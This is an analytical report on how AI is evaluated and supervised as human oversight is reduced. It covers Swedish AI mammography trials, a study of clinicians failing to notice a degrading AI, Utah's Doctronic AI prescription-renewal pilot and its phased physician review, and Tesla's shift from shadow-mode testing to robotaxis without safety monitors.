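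Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this method or to ordinary double reading. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The software failed to process 342 mammograms. Radiologists read these in the ordinary way, which was easy because the trial still had enough people to do it.

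The researchers first checked for safety after 80,033 women had taken part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, reports that screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. That difference could have been due to chance, but it gave no sign that women in the AI group were worse off. The table shows the final results. The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026); the interval cancer counts are calculated from the rates it reports.

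| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The number of women recalled who didn't have cancer was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Unlike ScreenTrustCAD, this study compared women who were actually screened with AI to women who were screened without it.

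The trials don't measure the same thing, so averaging their results would make little sense. In ScreenTrustCAD the AI gave an independent opinion, while in MASAI it influenced how the radiologists read the images. MASAI's results also don't show how much of the benefit came from concentrating on high-risk images and how much from the AI's marks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combined the trials with a Korean study but advised readers not to use the combined figure.

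### Why interval cancers matter

An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't find and a doctor diagnoses before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, and others grew quickly afterwards.

A programme can't judge a new method only by how many cancers it finds, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never make a woman ill. Finding more of these leads to unnecessary operations. But if a method finds more of the dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up between screenings.

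Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that ScreenTrustCAD's design rules out comparing interval cancers between reading methods. Both radiologists and the AI read the same women's images. Only the second radiologist flagged eight of the cancers, and all eight were diagnosed. If the AI had replaced that radiologist, those women would have gone home without a diagnosis, and some would probably have come back with interval cancers. A cancer that all three readers missed counted equally against every combination of readers. In a randomised trial, each woman gets only one method, so researchers can follow both groups and compare their interval cancers.

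In MASAI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if the rate was no more than 20% higher than with double reading. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed, with the upper end just below the limit of 1.20. The trial makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely but doesn't show a decrease, although AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes one.

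Sensitivity in the table is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With AI, this is 338 out of about 420. The improvement is statistically significant, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds harmless tumours. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the 76 would therefore not have been detected within two years. Later screenings might have found them, or they might never have caused harm.

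*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, takes the more hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. This is good evidence against the idea that AI mainly finds harmless cancers. Results from the next screening rounds would be better evidence, because fewer cancers should remain to be found then if AI finds them earlier.

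### Clearing images with no human reader

As far as public reports show, no breast-screening programme was routinely letting AI clear mammograms without a human reader by November 2026, but researchers have tested the idea. AuntMinnie describes a trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues that included 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%.

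OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* calls the method "partially autonomous", but the trial was paired, like ScreenTrustCAD, so the same mammograms also went through ordinary double reading. The AI was in effect in shadow mode for the images it cleared. The trial can show how many cancers radiologists found among those images, but not how many more interval cancers there would have been if no radiologist had read them.

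In ScreenTrustCAD, AI-only reading found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. Dembrower told the conference that attention was now turning to AI-only reading. Under that approach, the 23 women whose cancers only radiologists had flagged would have received the all-clear. The AI-only figures also relied on radiologists, since two of them discussed every case the AI flagged.

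Dembrower and colleagues say an AI should take account of earlier mammograms and of symptoms, such as a lump that doesn't show on the image, before any hospital considers letting it read images alone. They also ask who would be responsible for a missed cancer, and how new radiologists would learn if they never saw most of the normal images. A sound test would be a randomised trial in which no radiologist reads the low-risk images in one group, and researchers count interval cancers in both.

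### Whether doctors notice when the AI fails

A radiologist still reads every mammogram, often with the AI's opinion in view. This protects patients only if the radiologist can recognise bad advice. In a 2004 experiment, Alberdi and colleagues tested an older generation of computer aids. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule the computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. That range alone doesn't show how many of those cases they would have got wrong without a computer.

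In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI gets steadily worse. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate. They then edited its answers to make it less reliable with every ten recordings. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer first and could then change it.

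| Recordings | AI's answers correct | Participants' final answers correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above 60% |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above 50% |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

At the start, participants would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Later they corrected some of its mistakes, but they still did worse than people without its help. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings. There were only two possible answers, so participants were wrong only when they agreed with it, which they did 42% of the time.

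Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the number rose to 18. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last ten recordings, people who had decided first ended up 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the usual advice. The initial answers of people who decided first stayed about as accurate throughout, but they became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI.

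Other research supports having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Making people decide first may work better with an AI that makes occasional mistakes than with one that is breaking down, but nobody has shown this yet.

The heart-sound experiment is a limited guide to breast screening. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, and none had a patient to examine. Few real systems would fall from 90% reliability to 0% in 40 cases. Because the AI's reliability fell in the same order for everyone, tiredness may have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures may explain some of the errors in the last ten cases.

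Even so, the result matters for a method like MASAI's. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the images, and she sees a score indicating that cancer is unlikely. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologist read without knowing the AI's assessment, so an AI error couldn't influence her first reading.

Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to spot a failing system, because they can watch for changes across many patients. A programme using Transpara, for example, expects about one mammogram in ten to get the top score. If the share dropped to one in twenty-five for a month, the programme could return to double reading for everyone while it looked for the cause, provided it still had enough radiologists.

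## Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has agreed to a plan that would eventually take physicians out of most individual decisions about prescription renewals, whereas a radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish screening trials. An AI system from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. For example, someone who has run out of refills for a daily blood-pressure pill answers the system's questions online, pays $4 and collects the medicine from a pharmacy.

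The pilot began in December 2025, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. It started in limited operation, with a physician approving each renewal, and without the silent trial that some hospitals run first.

### How Utah set its rules aside

Utah normally leaves prescription renewals to licensed professionals. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it offer companies "regulatory mitigation", a promise not to enforce certain state rules against a particular product for a limited time. The profession's regulator, here the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement.

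The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the Division will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules. Privacy law and patients' right to sue still apply, and either the Office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

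Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### What the system may renew, and what it checks

The system can renew about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

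Each request goes through these steps:

1. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, an American network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
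4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription or refers the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

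### What 250 reviewed renewals can show

The Office's agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase 3, physicians also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

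The first number, 250, is now counted differently. The agreement sets it at 250 patients across all drugs, while Becker's reported at launch that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to advance, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately.

This is an improvement. The agreement sorts its drugs into about nine classes. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly across them, each class would have about 28, and a class with no errors could still have a true error rate of roughly 10%.

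With 250 cases in each group and no errors found, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%, as in section 1's refund example. That rules out a system that mishandles one patient in twenty, but not one that makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in a hundred. A system that makes such a mistake once in a thousand renewals would have a 78% chance of making none in 250. Another 1,000 cases without errors in phase 2 would lower the bound to 0.24%, but in that phase patients would receive the medicine before anyone checked the decision.

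The agreement also sets no targets for the phase 1 measures it lists, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The Office must approve the move to phase 2, but there is no published threshold for approval. In a similar pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health's system to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

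### Where the 99.2% came from

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, are among the study's authors. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the finding hadn't been peer-reviewed.

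Axios also reports that the Department of Commerce described the result as agreement on prescription recommendations, which makes it sound more relevant to renewals than it is. A patient with a sore throat brings a new problem to the consultation, whereas the difficulty in a renewal is noticing that an old treatment no longer suits the patient. The 99.2% agreement was a reason to try the system on renewals under supervision, but it is weak evidence of how often the system would get them right.

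### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot itself. The table applies the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* to 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---:|
| Renew (72%) | Renewal appropriate | 655 |
| Renew (72%) | More information needed | 65 |
| Refer to a physician (28%) | Referral appropriate | 193 |
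| Refer to a physician (28%) | Too cautious | 87 |

Physicians therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. That rate would fail Legion's 98% gate, although a physician who asks for a recent blood test may not consider the renewal dangerous. The Office says that in the disagreements it received early in the pilot, the risk ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate".

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a higher figure, 97%, which counts every renewal that either of two physicians accepted. The second physician reviewed a case whenever the first wanted more information. This method can only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, and some of those might have failed a second review.

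The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new illness, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal and count as agreeing. The physicians were approving a machine's recommendation rather than deciding independently, which could have introduced automation bias. Neither news report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state has started an independent review.

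Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals too cautious. The Office said it was in no hurry to make that change. If Doctronic makes the system less cautious, the renewals most likely to go wrong will be the ones it used to refer, and the existing record contains no automatic approvals of these. Physicians would need to review a new batch before the Office relied on the old agreement rate.

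### Deliberate misuse

Outside security researchers also tested the system by trying to make it misbehave. About three months after launch, the Office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the researchers had found potential weaknesses someone could deliberately exploit. The Office replied that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits stopped the system from supplying controlled substances.

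That answer is reasonable for ordinary patients but less complete for people who set out to deceive the system, which doctors' groups had worried about at launch. Excluding controlled drugs removes the most obvious reward for deception, but other drugs on the list can still harm someone who shouldn't be taking them. Checking 250 requests from honest patients would reveal almost nothing about this risk.

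### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The American Medical Association objected as soon as the state announced the pilot. In a statement quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, its chief executive, John Whyte, warned that using AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients.

A stronger challenge came from within the state government on 20 April, when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Without this, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

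The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic was following the process as designed, with physicians involved throughout.

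The state's answer deals with the risk in phase 1 but doesn't settle the state medical board's main objection, which is to letting software make these decisions at all, as it would in phases 2 and 3. Leaving the board out before launch was also a mistake, since Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board. The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

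### Access to medicines and missed changes

The case for the pilot is that patients come to harm when they can't renew a prescription. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills and misses doses during a three-week wait for an appointment, which raises the risk of a stroke. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to a survey that the Office cites in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

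The Office and Doctronic also cite an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Most of those deaths have little to do with renewals. Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug. About three months into the pilot, the Office had no robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients, because it had planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases.

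A fair comparison also has to include current renewal practice. In some clinics, a covering clinician approves requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already provide an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, either a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission.

However, a patient's condition can change in ways that no questionnaire reveals. Suppose a woman has taken the diabetes drug metformin for years while her kidneys have slowly deteriorated. She feels well and answers every question honestly. Surescripts shows only that she has collected her tablets on time, but a physician with her medical record could see her blood tests. Drug Topics (2026) reports a similar objection, that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, but the AI can't.

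The Office accepts much of this. It acknowledges in its memorandum that medical history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, so the comparison with emergency refills is limited. It considered requiring either access to the patient's record or a free video appointment before renewal. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend one or the other and record the reason if the patient declined, because a strict rule might exclude people without a regular doctor.

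Part of the Office's reasoning is weak. It says a compulsory record check would add little because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum it identifies metformin, which is on the list, as a drug for which kidney tests matter. It also asks for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

The extra checks it proposed for riskier drugs are more convincing. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the system should ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer is yes. Patients on these drugs should also see a physician after about 90 days. The Office has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

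More reviews of the same kind wouldn't show how often the system misses a change, because the reviewers and the AI both lack the same information. Independent physicians could take a random sample of renewals, obtain the full medical records and decide whether they would have renewed each prescription. Patients without records would need an examination or a blood test instead.

### Who is liable

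Doctronic is responsible for the system's operation, and a patient harmed by it can sue the company. Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the Office describes as the prescriber of record.

However, the agreement gives that physician unusual protection. The Division won't discipline a physician over a renewal if the physician relied on the AI, served only as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. This promise is hard to reconcile with the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which states that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". The protection covers only action by the Division, so it doesn't stop a patient from suing the physician.

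Doctronic originally claimed in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists updated terms among the changes to the pilot. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar quoted by TechTarget, had called the contract murky about who would be accountable for injuries. The Office later included her in its healthcare advisory group.

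### The pilot in late 2026

Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and continuing the pilot required a new decision by the Office. As of November, there was no known public announcement of an extension or of any group of drugs entering phase 2.

The state meanwhile expanded the wider programme, announcing three more pilots on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health will treat mild to moderate acne, which includes prescribing new medicines. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the work.

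The Office has written stricter requirements for systems that start new treatments. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and it must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it. A severe adverse event automatically returns the system to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic return to an earlier stage, although the Office can demand a plan to fix a problem or can end the pilot. Returning to full review should be practical, since Doctronic says it has more than 100 physicians in Utah.

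## Tesla: from shadow mode to robotaxis without a monitor

Tesla announced in 2016 that its cars would run self-driving software in shadow mode while their owners drove. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers in robotaxis with nobody inside to supervise. For most of the time in between, the software was in limited operation, steering customers' cars while the owners supervised. A driver may have only a second or two to notice and correct a mistake, whereas Utah's physicians can take their time reviewing a prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

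### What the cars compare in shadow mode

In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that every new Tesla would have the equipment for full autonomy, including a computer 40 times as powerful as the previous one. The software would first run in the background. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that Tesla wanted to know when the software might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been driving.

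While the owner drives, the software computes what it would do, and the system compares this with what the driver did. The car sends data to Tesla wirelessly.

Companies with a permit to test self-driving cars in California report to the state each year. In its letter for 2017, quoted by the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in shadow mode. The company compared those features with how people drove and with Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system. It reported no autonomous driving on California's public roads that year. Shadow miles don't count as autonomous under state law, because a person is driving.

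A later letter, quoted by the news site Electrek, describes a more selective practice in which Tesla might run features in the background or collect data on particular road situations it wanted for training. By April 2019, Tesla was drawing on 425,000 customers' cars and said it could shadow-test many millions of miles a day, according to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*.

### Finding training examples and proving safety

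Tesla can use these comparisons to find examples for training, or to show that the software is safe. The second use demands much more.

Suppose Tesla wants video of objects that have fallen off lorries (an invented example). Such objects are too rare for a test team to find by driving around. But if a driver swerves where the shadow software would have carried straight on, the disagreement marks a few seconds of video worth sending in. Engineers look at the clip, find a mattress in the road and train the next version on it. They don't need to know how often the software agreed with drivers overall, and if most clips show nothing interesting, they have only lost some time. A huge fleet is an advantage here, although Axios noted that it wasn't clear whether Tesla's data trained software better than the data other companies collected more deliberately.

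To prove that its software is safe, Tesla would have to score the whole comparison, as the shop does in section 1. It would also have to separate the results by software version and publish enough for outsiders to check them. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, reported in 2016 that the company would need large amounts of data to convince regulators, and that shadow mode would supply statistics comparing the software with human drivers.

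As of November 2026, Tesla is not known to have disclosed how often its shadow software disagreed with drivers, how often the software was right, or what result Tesla required before letting a feature steer.

Tesla publishes safety reports on Full Self-Driving, its more advanced software for customers' cars, but these cover cars that the software steers while the owner watches. Tesla claims that these cars have a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article that disputes the claim. Even if the figure is right, it measures the software and the driver together, so the software's mistake isn't counted when an owner grabs the wheel and prevents a crash.

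### Why matching a driver is weak proof

Shadow mode can give good evidence about a function that acts rarely and briefly, such as automatic emergency braking. If the software would have braked hard but the driver carried on without encountering an obstacle, the software raised a false alarm. If the driver hit a parked van and the software would have braked two seconds earlier, engineers can calculate how much slower the impact would have been.

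Shadow mode provides much weaker evidence about software that steers for a whole journey. Most driving is easy, so almost any working software will agree with the driver most of the time. A high agreement rate over billions of miles may therefore be poor evidence of how the software would act in the few seconds in which people crash. Software could also score well by copying drivers' mistakes. When the software and the driver disagree, both may be right, because one careful driver will wait behind a bus that another safely overtakes.

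Small errors also accumulate once the software is in control, as section 1 explained. If it points the car 0.2 degrees to the left of the lane's direction at 34 miles per hour, the car drifts about 5 centimetres each second. Without correction, the car would be a metre off course after 20 seconds, enough in most lanes to put its wheels over the line.

Good software would detect the drift and steer back. Engineers can rarely check this in shadow mode, because drivers seldom let their cars get into that position. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of ways to improve driving software, lists recovery among the abilities that open-loop tests can't measure. These tests also can't measure how the software interacts with other road users. If the software would have cut in front of a van, nobody can tell from the record whether the van's driver would have braked in time.

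### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Researchers have tested this by scoring the same software twice. They first compare its choices with recorded driving, then let it drive in a simulator, where its decisions move the car. The first test is open-loop, like shadow mode, but it uses stored data rather than a live feed.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images. They measured how far each network's steering differed from an expert program's on recorded drives, then let the networks drive in a simulated town and weather that were new to them. Among the half of the networks with the smallest errors, the correlation between the usual measure of error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39.

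Two of the networks did about equally well on the recordings. One then crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. The network that crashed had made a large steering mistake in a bend on the recordings, but too briefly to have much effect on the average.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble what a car sees when it has turned off course. This suggests that open-loop tests improve if they include situations that a good driver would avoid. The experiment was limited because all the driving was simulated and the networks controlled only the steering.

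*Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared programs that plan a car's path. PDM-Open, which worked mainly from the centre line of the route, scored 86 in the open-loop test and 54 in the closed-loop test. PDM-Closed, which followed rules and took account of other traffic, scored 44 in the open-loop test and 92 in the closed-loop test. Choosing between them by open-loop score would therefore have meant picking the program that drove worse in the closed-loop test.

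Recent results are more mixed. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five models. The model that did best in the open-loop test was not the best at driving, but the one that did worst in the test was also the worst at driving. An open-loop test may therefore be good enough to reject very poor software.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results for newer models. Of seven models, UniAD stayed closest to the recorded paths but got the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt drove best, although three others stayed closer to those paths.

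They also examined a newer open-loop score, based on whether a planned path would hit something or leave the road and how much progress the car would make. Across eight models, this score and the driving score produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90. The biggest exception was SafeDrive, which came third in the open-loop test but fifth in driving because it was so cautious that it lost points for slowness. Eight models are a small sample, and ranking models correctly is easier than showing that one of them rarely crashes. Still, the newer score is more useful than distance from a human driver's path.

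Wang and colleagues suggest that a "snowball effect" explains some of the remaining difference. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in a four-second open-loop test, but on a full route it may miss a green light, fall further behind while waiting for the next one, and run out of time.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, recommends supporting strong claims with both a test on real recordings and a closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts. Tesla told California in its 2017 letter that, in addition to shadow mode, it used simulators, test tracks and a fleet of its own engineering cars.

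### The Uber crash in Tempe

After simulation, developers usually let the software drive on public roads with a safety driver ready to take over. Uber was testing a self-driving car this way in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in November 2019.

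According to the Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she was going. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid her. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it while Uber's software was driving so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other.

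The safety driver's job was to handle failures like this one. She had repeatedly looked down at her phone during the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The Board gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's supervision. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It could check on its safety drivers by reviewing recordings from inside the cars, but rarely did. The Board described the wider problem as *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying close attention to a system that nearly always works. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and resumed them in Pittsburgh nine months later with two people in each car.

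Better software can lead to more crashes if it makes drivers less attentive. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and an alert driver misses one mistake in 1,000. The car then crashes every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a mistake every 1,000 miles, but the driver has relaxed and now misses one in 50, so the car crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. These figures are invented, but they show why a company has to measure the driver's attention as well as the software's mistakes.

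### Owners as safety drivers

Most people who supervise Tesla's software are ordinary customers, whereas Uber's safety driver was an employee whom the company had trained and could monitor. Autopilot and the version of Full Self-Driving in customers' cars are Level 2 systems on the SAE scale from section 1, so the driver has to watch the road at all times.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, finished an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a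 system that let them do so little of the driving.

These numbers show that many owners weren't ready when they needed to take over, but not how often owners fail as supervisors, because nobody counted the times they took over and prevented a crash. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls through a software update. Crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough. In a separate investigation, NHTSA has asked Tesla for information on every version of Full Self-Driving.

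The product names may also have encouraged too much trust. According to a Reuters report carried by Just Auto on a memo by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Tesla said its software was still "firmly in L2". The DMV warned that there could be tragic consequences if people misunderstood the software's limits.

In December 2025 the California DMV found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading. A judge had proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot before the sales suspension would apply, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*.

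Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal crashes found in federal filings. Parts of the records are blacked out, so the public cannot easily learn what the software and the drivers did.

### From monitored rides to an empty front seat

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Its first passengers were mainly influencers and a few selected customers, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car. Tesla tested cars without a monitor in December and began carrying passengers in them on 22 January 2026.

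Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the company was starting with a small number of unmonitored cars alongside a larger fleet that still had monitors. This was sensible because a fault would affect only a few cars, and Tesla could compare the unmonitored cars with monitored ones on the same streets.

Some early riders saw a second car following theirs. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed what these chase cars were doing. If the people in them could intervene, Tesla was still supervising the robotaxis from another car.

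The unmonitored fleet stayed tiny for months. In March, Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, an openly hostile article, cited an online tracker that listed only eight such cars among Austin's 37 robotaxis. At least four of the eight had not appeared for 30 days. Tesla may have returned them to monitored service, a step back, or the tracker's contributors may have missed them.

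*Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August, all 170 Austin rides on a crowdsourced tracker, in 54 different cars, had taken place without a monitor. Tesla had not confirmed this.

On 3 September Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) lists the cities where they did so as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had monitors because of California's permit rules (see the next section). In October, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated the robotaxi fleet at 1,000 vehicles. That estimate is not comparable with the tracker's count of cars in a single city.

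Texas and Florida allow cars to run without a monitor, so Tesla could decide when to remove its monitors. It is not known to have published a criterion for doing so, such as a maximum number of interventions per mile. Rather than loosening one restriction at a time, it removed monitors, entered new cities and introduced a new vehicle, the Cybercab, all within a few months.

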